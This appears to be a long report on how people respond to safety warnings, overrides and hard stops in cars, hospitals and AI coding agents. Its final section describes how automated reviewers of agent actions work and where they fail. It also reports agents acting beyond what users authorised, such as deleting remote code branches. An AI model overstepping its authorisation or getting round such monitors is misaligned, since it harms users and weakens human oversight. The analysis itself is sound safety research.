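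Ten of these drivers also appear in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), so the two studies are not independent. According to a correction to that article, drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the start. In the later analysis, hands-off driving with Pilot Assist rose from 0.5% to 6.2% of the time in group A. There was no such increase in group B, whose drivers almost never took both hands off.

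### What drivers think the car can do

Wider research supports over-reliance as part of the explanation. The Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a British review of 59 studies of partial automation, found that trust generally rose with familiarity. Drivers often overestimated these systems, and too much trust was associated with less monitoring and more phone use.

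Some of the misunderstandings concern serious dangers. In one of the review's surveys, which had more than 700 respondents, only 9% knew that Autopilot could not accurately detect pedestrians at night. Yet respondents generally agreed that they had to monitor the system (an average of 3.87 out of 5). Drivers can accept that they must supervise the car without knowing where it is most likely to fail. Months of use may not correct this, because someone who uses the system mainly on motorways will seldom encounter pedestrians while using it.

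Drivers' ratings of how well they understand the system aren't a very reliable measure of what they know either. In two of the studies, drivers rated their knowledge highly but did badly on questions about the system's limits, although a Chinese study found that drivers' ratings largely matched their scores.

Making the system fail is the most direct test of over-reliance. Reagan and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Schwarz and others in which drivers took up other tasks and then did not recover from an unexpected failure, even though the researchers had told them to stay alert for one. However, some studies in the Department for Transport review found drivers about as engaged with partial automation as without it.

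### Do safer cars make people drive more dangerously?

Risk compensation is the claim that people tolerate a certain amount of risk, so when a safeguard reduces it, they use some of the gain to drive faster or do something else. In the strongest version of the claim, this cancels the safeguard's whole benefit.

How much extra risk that would take depends on how effective the safeguard is. If it cuts crashes by a share *e* when behaviour stays the same, drivers cancel the benefit by multiplying their underlying risk by

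1 / (1 − *e*)

Riskier driving cancels out a weak safeguard much more easily than a strong one. Drivers would have to become twice as dangerous to cancel out a safeguard that prevents half of crashes, but only about 11% more dangerous to cancel out one that prevents 10%.

The best evidence against the claim that drivers cancel out a safety system's benefit by taking more risks comes from emergency braking. IIHS's estimate that it halves front-to-rear crashes is based on the crash records of cars in ordinary use, so it already includes the effect of any extra risks drivers took. Reagan and colleagues note that studies repeatedly find fewer of the relevant crashes among cars with crash-avoidance systems than among cars without them. Drivers may still have taken some extra risks, and the benefit might have been larger if they had not changed their behavior.

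Partial driving automation fits better with the claim that people take more risks when they feel protected. Mueller and colleagues cite a survey in which drivers reported doing things they were not supposed to do more often, and for longer, when the system was on. They believed this was safer than doing the same things while driving unaided. That is close to deliberate risk compensation, although drivers who overestimate the system would give the same answer. In 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also said that neither field tests nor insurance claims had shown a safety benefit from adding continuous steering to adaptive cruise control. Distraction may have offset any benefit, or there may have been little benefit to begin with.

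The evidence on adaptive cruise control alone is mixed. A European field test found that drivers kept longer gaps and braked more gently with it, while other studies found that they did more unrelated tasks. In the Volvo trial, distraction with cruise control changed less over the month than with Pilot Assist, and not always in the same way.

The difference may be that emergency braking acts too rarely to give drivers spare time or attention, whereas partial automation frees their hands and eyes for most of a motorway journey. Even drivers who speed up with a safeguard may not be compensating for the added safety. The careful drivers in Ghent who sped up to the limit, for example, seem to have been following a cue from the pedal.

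### When people come to like the system

Acceptance can grow with time, as it did in the British speed-assistance trial, but use of Pilot Assist fell. In group C, its share of driving time dropped from 44% in the first fortnight to 24% in the second, and in group B it dropped from 13% to 6%. Distraction in group B rose as use fell, perhaps because drivers who distrusted the system had largely stopped using it and so contributed little to the average.

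A survey that questions people only once can't detect how they change over months of use. MdynamiX found high acceptance and trust for adaptive cruise control among European drivers and lower levels for lane keeping, particularly in bad weather. Those results could mean that people came to trust cruise control with experience or that they liked it from the first day.

Greater acceptance improves safety when it keeps a driver from switching off emergency braking, but with partial automation it may lead the driver to stop watching the road. Researchers who measure acceptance should therefore also measure how closely drivers monitor the road.

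### How long a study needs to be

Researchers can detect habituation within minutes in a laboratory, and Tesla drivers' responses to reminders changed noticeably after one week. Reliance takes longer to measure. In groups A and B, distraction rose only in the second fortnight, and Mueller and colleagues could not say whether their drivers' behaviour had settled by week 4. In the British speed trial, four months was too short to show how often drivers would override the system in the long run.

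Six months of use therefore looks like a sensible minimum for studying a safeguard that people meet every day, with a period of measurement before that use begins. Observation should continue until behaviour stays the same from one month to the next. Rare warnings need far longer, because adaptation depends on how many times people see a warning as well as on how much time passes. The students in the app experiment saw about 71 warnings in three weeks. Someone who gets one warning a month would need almost six years to see as many, a period that only manufacturers' logs are likely to cover.

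A longer trial is also more likely to include software changes. The Volvos received two updates during data collection and the Teslas ran 12 versions of their operating system, so researchers need to record which version each person was using. At the end of the trial, they could change the warning's look for some participants and its timing for others, and test everyone's knowledge of the system. That would help separate habituation, learning and over-reliance in the same group of people.

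Few studies last long enough to show how users adapt over months. Of the 30 real-world studies in the Department for Transport review, only five followed drivers in everyday use over extended periods. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology group has begun following Tesla owners in their own cars for longer, to find out whether habits from the first month persist.

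## What happens when a safeguard cannot be overridden, or only with a stated reason?

In model year 1974, American regulators required every new car to have a seat-belt interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Drivers could not get used to this the way they can get used to a warning sound. Congress ended the requirement the same year.

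### The car that would not start

Cars built from 1972 had a light and a buzzer that came on if someone drove off unbelted. Drivers permanently disabled them by leaving the belt buckled behind the seat or tying a knot in it. In 1974 cars, the starter motor therefore worked only if the occupant pulled out or fastened the belt after a sensor had detected them in the seat.

NHTSA, the road safety regulator, wanted airbags or automatic belts and treated the interlock as a stopgap. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) found only one study of the interlock that NHTSA had funded beforehand. In that study, rental-car drivers wore belts on 56% of trips with an interlock and about 50% with a buzzer, a difference that could be due to chance. A third of each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

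In early observations on the road in six urban areas, 59% of drivers wore a belt in 1974 cars, compared with 28% in 1973 cars. The interlock may not explain all of the difference, because the 1974 cars also had a one-piece lap and shoulder belt. *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1976) found that belt use then fell steeply in the 19 cities surveyed.

| Front-seat occupants | February 1974 | June 1975 |
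|---|---|---|
| 1974 cars, lap and shoulder belt | 64% | 35% |
| 1974 cars, any belt | 76% | 43% |
| 1973 cars, any belt | 27% | 20% |

Workarounds explain much of the fall. Westefeld and Phillips interviewed 2,226 owners and drivers of 1974 cars for an earlier report, *Safety Belt Interlock System* (1975). One in three said someone had disabled the interlock, most often by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13% left it connected but got around it, for example by buckling the belt behind their back or hooking it to the door handle.

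Some of these drivers had a good reason. About one in five reported a fault, most commonly that the car would not start even with the belt fastened, and half of those were still driving with the fault uncorrected. The interlock also stopped people from idling the engine or moving the car a few metres without a belt. Overall, 59% had an unfavourable impression of the interlock and 36% had a favourable one.

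Many of them wrote to Congress. Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported that the House of Representatives, impressed by the volume and vehemence of the letters, had voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement. The ban became law on 27 October 1974 and also stopped NHTSA from requiring any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

### The buzzer did better than the interlock

For a short time after the ban, carmakers sold cars with the interlock disconnected but the seat sensor, light and continuous buzzer still working. In December 1975, Westefeld and Phillips asked owners of 1975 cars which system their car had come with and whether they wore a belt.

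| System on delivery | Wear a belt | No working system by the time of the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous light and buzzer | 70% | 20% |
| Interlock, with the same light and buzzer | 50% | 36% |
| Light and buzzer for 4 to 8 seconds | 33% | 4% |
| None | 24% | – |

Roadside observations of some of the same drivers put the four systems in the same order. The interlock cars had everything the buzzer cars had, plus the interlock, yet fewer of their drivers wore belts, probably because owners who disabled the interlock usually disabled the reminder too. Only 6% of the interlock cars had a disabled interlock but a working continuous light and buzzer. The size of the difference in belt use is uncertain because the systems were not randomly assigned and only 326 of the people interviewed had the buzzer version.

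By the time these figures came out, the law had also banned any requirement for the continuous buzzer. Its replacement, a chime and light lasting up to eight seconds, had almost no effect on belt use. In a test with rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers with the new reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of those with no reminder.

Later reminders were more persistent and increased seat belt use. *Intelligent seat belt reminders*, a field study in European cities, found that 97.5% of drivers wore belts in cars with modern reminders, compared with 85.8% in similar models without them. If the reminders caused the whole difference, they would cut the number of unbelted drivers by more than four fifths, but people who buy cars with reminders may be more willing to wear a belt anyway. In the United States, NHTSA found a smaller gain of 3 to 4 percentage points, from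 a base of 85%.

Most of the people in these averages would have buckled up anyway. Kidd and Singer (2019), in *The effects of persistent audible seat belt reminders and a speed-limiting interlock*, tested 49 drivers who had recently been ticketed for not wearing a seat belt and said they didn't always wear one. According to IIHS's *Belt reminders can be just as effective as interlocks*, a speed-limiting interlock, a continuous reminder and a 100-second reminder each raised belt use by 30% to 34% compared with an intermittent reminder. An interlock that locked the gear selector raised it by only 16%. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes an earlier trial of the gear interlock, in which six of the 16 drivers who had it got around it at least once.

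According to David Kidd, many people just forget to buckle up, so a persistent reminder is enough for them, while an interlock doesn't always help with people who really dislike seat belts. Those people have the strongest motive to find a workaround. An interlock therefore adds less than its designers might expect.

American law has partly relaxed its restrictions on seat-belt interlocks. Until 2012, a safety standard could not "require or allow" carmakers to comply by fitting one (U.S. Code, 2009). Under the current text, the U.S. Code's *Nonuse of safety belts*, a standard still may not require an interlock, but carmakers may offer one. Automotive Fleet reports that General Motors did so on some 2015 fleet vehicles.

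Congress also repealed the eight-second limit in 2012. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025) requires a sound when a trip starts with someone unbelted in a front seat. The sound must last at least 30 seconds and continue whenever the car is going at 10 km/h or more. NHTSA's interim rule of the same title (2026) gives most carmakers until September 2028 to comply.

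About 93% of model year 2022 vehicles already had an audible front-seat warning lasting at least 90 seconds, so the new rule mostly follows what buyers had accepted. NHTSA has a legal reason to check buyers' acceptance first, citing a court ruling that the agency "cannot fulfill its statutory responsibility unless it considers popular reaction".

### A prescription the software blocked

Doctors can't unplug hospital software, so a hard stop there should be harder to defeat. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues tested a "nearly hard stop" on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect enough to cause serious bleeding. With this kind of stop, a doctor who still wants the drug has to take a slower route, usually a call to the pharmacy. The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians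 at two Philadelphia medical centres to either the stop or the hospitals' standard practice.

In the trial, an alert succeeded if the doctor didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reports that 57.2% of alerts succeeded in the hard-stop group and 13.5% in the other group. That is a much larger change than nearly any redesign of a soft alert has produced. But ten minutes is a short window, and when the Seoul researchers looked for repeat orders over 48 hours, most of the apparent compliance in their sample disappeared.

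The committee that protects research participants ended the trial early, after six months, because four patients in the hard-stop group had waited too long for a drug they needed. None of them was harmed, according to Penn Medicine, but similar delays might have harmed later patients.

The four delays came from a trial that produced only 342 alerts. Even if every alert had been in the hard-stop group, more than one in 100 would have led to a harmful kind of delay. A large hospital system that blocked many drug pairs this way would see such delays regularly. Whether the hard stop was justified depends on how many serious bleeds it prevented, and the trial had too few alerts to measure that reliably.

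When the most severe alerts in the study by Edrees and colleagues were changed from hard stops to soft ones, clinicians overrode most of them, and nearly all of those overrides were wrong. So removing a hard stop can be as harmful as adding one if the alerts are accurate.

A later review of hard stops in medical software, which TechTarget summarises, concluded that they have an important role but need careful testing with the people who will use them, and that hospitals that skip this testing are more likely to get unintended consequences. One of the studies that reported good acceptance probably did so because the hard stops seldom appeared. A doctor can spare the time for a phone call once a year, but will look for a way round hard stops that appear five times a day, much as nurses can get past a hard limit on an infusion pump by running the pump without its drug library.

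### Speed control without an override

European law forbids speed assistance that drivers can't override, but researchers tried such systems before the law existed. *Intelligent Speed Adaptation*, by the Dutch roads agency Rijkswaterstaat, describes a year-long trial that began in October 1999. In part of Tilburg, 20 cars and a bus slowed automatically to limits of 30, 50 and 80 km/h. Each of the 120 drivers used one of the cars for six weeks.

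Trial participants accepted the system better than the researchers had expected, and those with more experience of it were more accepting. The researchers noted that their data looked much like a Hawthorne effect, in which people respond well because they know someone is studying them. Six weeks in a trial car is also a weaker test of acceptance than owning the car. Rental customers put up with the 1974 interlock for a few days, for example, while owners learned to unplug it within months.

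Comte (2001) found that speed control in a driving simulator lowered average and maximum speeds at places such as bends and village entrances. On real roads, only maximum speeds fell, probably because the sample was small and traffic varied a lot. These reductions occurred on stretches where speeding is a problem.

Drivers felt more frustrated and thought they were losing time when they used a system they couldn't override. They also made worse choices about which gaps in traffic to accept. Comte suggests frustration may explain this. A driver held at 50 km/h can't make up lost time on the straight, but can still try to do so at the next junction by pulling out in front of someone. Safety gained in one part of the journey may then be partly lost in another, and a speed recorder wouldn't show the loss.

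Drivers accepted a speed-limiting system more readily if they could override it, especially if they said they tended to speed. Safety campaigners would most like to restrain these drivers, who are also the most likely to reject a car that restrains them. In the British trial, drivers' highest speeds fell even though they could override the system. The override modestly reduced the system's control over speed, but it let drivers get out of a misjudged overtaking manoeuvre or respond when the system had the wrong speed limit.

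### A reason, a record and a review

Designers can compromise between a soft stop and a hard stop by letting the user proceed at once but requiring a reason, keeping a record and having someone check it later. Hospitals call this "breaking the glass", after the pane that covers a fire alarm.

Patients Know Best's *Access a patient record in an emergency (Break the glass access)* describes an online record system in which a clinician without permission to see a record can open it by selecting an option to confirm that the patient's safety requires it. The system warns the clinician that it will log the event, then opens the record until they log out. A registered patient gets an email about the access, and the organisation's privacy officer gets a report of every such access.

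Other systems require more detail. The Victorian Government's *Break glass protection*, guidance for clinicians in the Australian state, includes a menu of reasons such as a referral, an emergency or a supervisor's request. Anyone who picks "Other" has to explain why. A menu is quick and makes the answers easy to count, but it lets people pick the first plausible item. As with drug alerts, the reason is of little use unless someone checks what happened next.

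Checking seems to be the weak part of requiring a reason for an override. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the national privacy regulator, surveyed healthcare organisations about emergency access to My Health Record, the national patient record. Its *Handling of personal information* reports that only 14 respondents, or 5%, gave no reason the law allows, but fewer than 13% reviewed the system's access logs.

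The 5% is a share of respondents, so it doesn't show how often clinicians give an empty or false reason. An organisation answering its regulator also has a strong incentive to name a lawful reason. The 13% is more worrying, and the same incentive may have inflated it. If nobody reads the log, an employee who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity risks little by choosing "emergency", unless the neighbour is notified.

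More frequent use makes review harder. Some American health systems put break-the-glass barriers on the records of all their employees. The American Medical Association's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* advises limiting them to employees who have asked for one. That should also help reviewers. If staff have to break the glass for ordinary care, the log fills with legitimate entries and the privacy officer has the same base-rate problem as the nurse, because the few improper entries become hard to find.

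### The wrong drug from the cabinet

Many American hospitals keep drugs on the ward in computerised cabinets, which normally release a drug only after a pharmacist has checked the order. An override lets a nurse take a drug before that check, because a patient who has stopped breathing can't wait.

On 26 December 2017, a patient waiting for a scan at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee asked for something for anxiety, and a doctor ordered the sedative Versed. The inspectors' report, reproduced in ZDoggMD's *Incident Report 203*, includes the drug cabinet's records. The order was entered at 2:47 pm, and the pharmacy verified it two minutes later. At 2:59 a nurse used the cabinet's override and took out vecuronium instead. This drug paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, and the patient died.

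The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, reports in *ISMP calls for a system based response to errors not criminal prosecution* that the nurse had not found Versed in the patient's profile on the cabinet. She switched on the override, typed "VE" and chose the wrong drug from the results. No emergency required her to bypass the pharmacist, who had approved the right drug ten minutes earlier.

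The cabinet did display a warning that the drug was for urgent orders. Patient Safety Solutions' *More on Automated Dispensing Cabinet (ADC) Safety* (2019) calls this too vague and argues that the cabinet should have prompted for confirmation about intubation (insertion of a breathing tube). A nurse fetching a sedative could easily agree that the order was urgent, but a question about a breathing tube would have made no sense for a patient who was awake and talking.

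The institute says this could have happened anywhere, and in *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* it reports seeing the same weaknesses in many hospitals. *Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients Safe*, from the association of operating-room nurses (AORN), cites the institute's finding that staff too often treat the override as a routine step. Once people use an emergency override every day, it no longer prompts them to stop and think.

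The institute wants cabinets to require the first five letters of a drug's name. "VE" matches both Versed and vecuronium, while "VERSE" rules out vecuronium. Typing the extra letters takes a second or two and, unlike a second click, removes the wrong drug from the list. It would not help a nurse who had the wrong name in mind.

The cabinet recorded the override to the minute, which later helped inspectors reconstruct the error but couldn't protect the patient. Review after the event works best against deliberate misuse, because people who expect someone to check may decide not to snoop. It can't deter a nurse who believes she is holding a sedative, because she doesn't know she is making a mistake. Review can still reduce such errors indirectly if a hospital notices that overrides have become routine and fixes the cause.

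In a 2021 document, Vanderbilt University Medical Center measured overrides by volume and gave the benchmark as "undefined, keep as low as possible". A raw count rises when the hospital is busy, and the lowest possible number isn't the right target if some patients need a drug immediately. The share of overrides that had no urgent reason would be more useful, although someone would have to read the cases to calculate it.

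A jury convicted the nurse in March 2022 (Patient Safety Solutions, *A Healthcare Worker's Worst Fear*, 2022). The institute had opposed the prosecution and called for changes to the system instead. The institute's argument is stronger where a hospital depends on honest records, because staff who fear prison have a reason to record the safest-sounding explanation or not to report a near miss.

### When a hard stop is defensible

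A hard stop helps when someone would have overridden a true alert, and does damage when it blocks someone who was right. Let *t* be the share of alerts that are true, *w* the share of true alerts that people would wrongly override if they could, *H* the average harm from such a mistake, and *D* the average harm from blocking or delaying a legitimate action. If people would override every false alert, a hard stop does better than a soft one when

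*H* / *D* > (1 − *t*) / (*t* × *w*)

Only 1.9% of the alerts from the detector at the start of this report were true. If people wrongly overrode half of those true alerts, a hard stop would be justified only if a mistake were more than 100 times as harmful as a delay. If 90% of alerts were true, a hard stop would be justified even if a mistake were only a quarter as harmful as a delay. Alerts should therefore be accurate before they become hard stops, and few alerts in hospitals or cars are accurate enough.

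Severe harm raises *H*, but the same situations often raise *D* as well. Vecuronium kills a patient who is breathing unaided, but a patient who urgently needs a breathing tube may need the drug within seconds, so a complete lock on it would fail. A narrower lock could block the drug's release for a patient on the way to a scan but still allow it in an emergency room.

Another route to help lowers *D* if it is fast enough. The doctors in Philadelphia could still get the drug, but four patients waited too long. A designer who relies on a phone line therefore has to know how long callers wait at three in the morning. Similarly, the designer of an AI agent that will never run certain commands has to know how long users take to find someone who can.

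The formula also assumes that people can't defeat the hard stop. In 1974 a third of them did, and many lost the reminder too, so the comparison was between a warning that remained in place and an interlock that was often disabled. The microwave oven's door switch avoids all these problems. It nearly always detects correctly whether the door is open, nobody urgently needs to run the oven with it open, and the user can restart the oven after closing the door.

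## What do users of AI agents do with approval prompts?

An AI agent's approval prompt is much less selective than a microwave oven's door switch. It appears before whole classes of action, most of them harmless, and the agent stops work until the user answers.

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, because programmers were the first to use agents in large numbers. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, the user describes a task, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do anything from listing a folder to erasing it. Anthropic's documentation says that in Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The user can refuse the action, allow it once, or choose the option that Anthropic's *Configure permissions* calls "Yes, and don't ask again".

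Allowing an action once is an override, while "don't ask again" creates an allow rule.

### Ways to see fewer prompts

Answering prompts is tedious. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, quote a developer who complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Users can cut the number of prompts with allow rules, an isolated environment, a mode that doesn't prompt, or automated review.

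An allow rule can be narrow or broad. A rule for the command "npm test" lets the agent run a project's tests without asking. A rule for every command that starts with "python" looks similar in a settings file, but it lets the agent run any Python program, including one it has just written that deletes files.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach, for example to one folder with no network access. The agent can then work without asking for approval, because the computer enforces the limit even when no one is paying attention. The drawback is that the user has to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needs to do.

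Anthropic's "bypass permissions" mode turns off nearly all approval prompts, and the company recommends it only inside an isolated environment. Users can still make it the default, so that every session starts in this mode, and the risk warning doesn't reappear once they have accepted it. Speed assistance in European cars, by contrast, turns back on every time the car starts.

Automated review gives the decision to a second AI model, which checks proposed actions before they run and blocks those it classes as dangerous.

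### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts a task, and users rejected 39% of those plans.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, which Anthropic sees as a sign that many people click through by reflex. As with drug alerts, a high rate alone doesn't prove that they do. If one proposed action in 1,000 were dangerous, users who refused only the dangerous ones would refuse 0.1% of prompts. Claude Code's users refuse 3%, thirty times as many, presumably because the agent often goes about a task the wrong way without doing anything dangerous.

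Plans are easier to judge than single commands because they cover the whole task, and rejecting a plan only sends the agent back to revise it. The gap between 39% and 3% shows that people are willing to disagree with the agent when they can see what it plans to do, but because of these differences it doesn't measure how careless they are with prompts.

Users' settings are more worrying. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for Python and similar languages that in effect did the same. It is unclear from the article whether these two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with a handwritten rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who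 wrote rules wrote a broad one; otherwise, about half did.

A quarter of interactive sessions started in unprompted mode, though a small group of heavy users could account for many of those sessions. Of all users, 62% had at some time either used unprompted mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

OpenAI has seen similar habits among staff who use its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a "sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". One user had set a permanent allow rule for a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks off.

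Both companies published these figures to explain why they were moving users to automated review, so they had a reason to stress the failings of manual approval. But the figures come from logs and settings, which are more reliable than people's memories of what they clicked.

### More experience, fewer prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

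More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until the agent next stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

That reading is plausible, but interruptions don't replace approvals for every kind of risk. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing damage was not among the five most common reasons. Someone watching the screen can redirect an agent that has misunderstood the task, but can't recall an email or undo a deletion that took half a second. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming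 interface were irreversible.

The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The study covered only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent untrustworthy had probably stopped using it long before they reached 750 sessions. Some of the rise in automatic approval may therefore reflect their departure rather than changes in individual users' behavior.

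Independent surveys suggest that individual users become less careful with approval prompts over time. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners how they handled permission requests: 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the real share could be higher because developers may not notice or admit their own inattention.

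*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet and outside services.

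Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful with approvals. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers can read code later, but they have to answer a prompt in the middle of other work. Those who inspected the line-by-line changes in code, however, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review.

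Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Among developers who were aware of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. It is more likely that people who give agents more freedom see more go wrong than that awareness makes people careless. Training that only describes past incidents may therefore change little.

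Approvals go wrong partly because some prompts leave out information users need to judge the risk. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not told the user enough. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the user is approving whatever code that file contains, so even someone who reads the whole prompt can't tell whether it is safe. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they can't show how often approvals end badly.

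### Would people notice a dangerous command?

Measuring how well people judge approval prompts requires knowing which prompts are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Once in each session, a prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved.

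The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that the reviewer let through.

| | Tester approved | Tester stopped it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 800 | 137 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 110 | 6 | 116 |
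| Total | 910 | 143 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the reviewer could stop a command, the two together would have caught 943 of them, or 89.6%. Adding the tester would have raised the reviewer's catch rate by only about half a percentage point. The gain was small because testers stopped just 5% of the commands that the reviewer missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The missed commands may have looked less alarming.

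The result also depends on who makes the final decision. If a person could approve anything the reviewer had blocked, and did so as readily as these testers did, only the 137 commands that both had stopped (13% of the total) would stay blocked. People would probably look harder at a rare warning than at their fiftieth routine prompt, but a designer who lets users dismiss a block with one click could still lose most of the reviewer's benefit.

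Attention seemed to fade within a single session. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. This fits laboratory findings of habituation to security warnings. Another possible reason is that testers who click fastest also get through the most prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment and not on their own code, so they had less reason to read carefully and may have assumed that nothing could do harm. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic makes the product it was testing, and it published the results in the article announcing that automated review would become the default. Still, even if developers caught three times as many of these commands on their own projects, they would catch only about 41%.

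Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Anthropic didn't assign people to one mode or the other, and an AI model graded the harm. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often agents cause serious harm in general.

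### How the automated reviewer decides

Anthropic's automated review, called "auto mode", became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and has since become the default for interactive sessions on the other plans. The figures on approvals and settings therefore come from users who mostly started with manual prompts.

Claude Code allows most file reads and searches without sending them to the reviewer. It also allows most edits inside the project folder, which the user can usually inspect and undo. Shell commands and web requests generally go to the reviewer unless a narrow allow rule covers them. Claude Code does not apply broad allow rules, such as one covering all Python commands, because they would let the riskiest actions skip review.

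Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages of review. First, a fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, gives a one-word answer. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of web pages it has read, so neither the agent nor a hostile website can persuade the reviewer to approve an action.

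Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real "overeager" actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. An action is overeager when the agent, trying to help, does more than the user authorised. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it deleted copies of the code on a remote server when the user may have meant only the local ones.

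| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is the most realistic of the miss rates but also the least certain. The test had only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. It also included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so it left out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic has since changed the reviewer, which now normally runs on a newer model.

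In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), for example, is not permission to overwrite the project's history. People make the same mistake when they treat one approval as covering all similar actions.

We can use the base-rate formula to estimate the effect of the second stage if we assume again that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the reviewer misses dangerous actions as often as it missed the overeager ones. In 100,000 actions, 100 are then dangerous.

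| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8,492 | 7 | 1.1% |
| Both stages | 400 | 17 | 17% |

With both stages, about one block in six is correct, compared with one in 92 for the filter alone. The two stages together miss about ten more dangerous actions than the filter alone but make about 8,100 fewer false blocks. If all 100,000 actions produced a prompt instead, only one prompt in 1,000 would concern a dangerous action.

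Most false blocks cause the user little trouble, because Claude Code sends the reason for a block back to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. But in cars and hospitals, a person has to deal with each false alarm.

Anthropic says the reviewer makes work done without approval prompts much safer but is "arguably a regression" for anyone who actually reads every prompt carefully. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

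### What happens after repeated blocks

If the automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Automated review resumes once the user approves the prompted action. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce 20 false blocks, so random errors probably don't explain why a session reaches either limit. The agent may keep trying something it shouldn't do, or, as Anthropic's documentation suggests, the reviewer may lack information about the user's systems.

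A prompt that follows several blocks deserves more attention than a routine one, but the user may be annoyed by then. Anthropic's two articles on auto mode don't report how often people approve these prompts.

Users can clear many blocks by telling the agent that the action is allowed. They have to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "You can force-push" isn't enough if it doesn't name the branch whose history the agent would overwrite. This requirement is more useful than an extra click because the user has to state what is at risk, and the permission normally covers only that one action.

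A few blocks, such as the reviewer's rules against sending code or passwords to an outside service, stay in place whatever the user says in the conversation. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. In a terminal, pressing Shift+Tab once exits auto mode.

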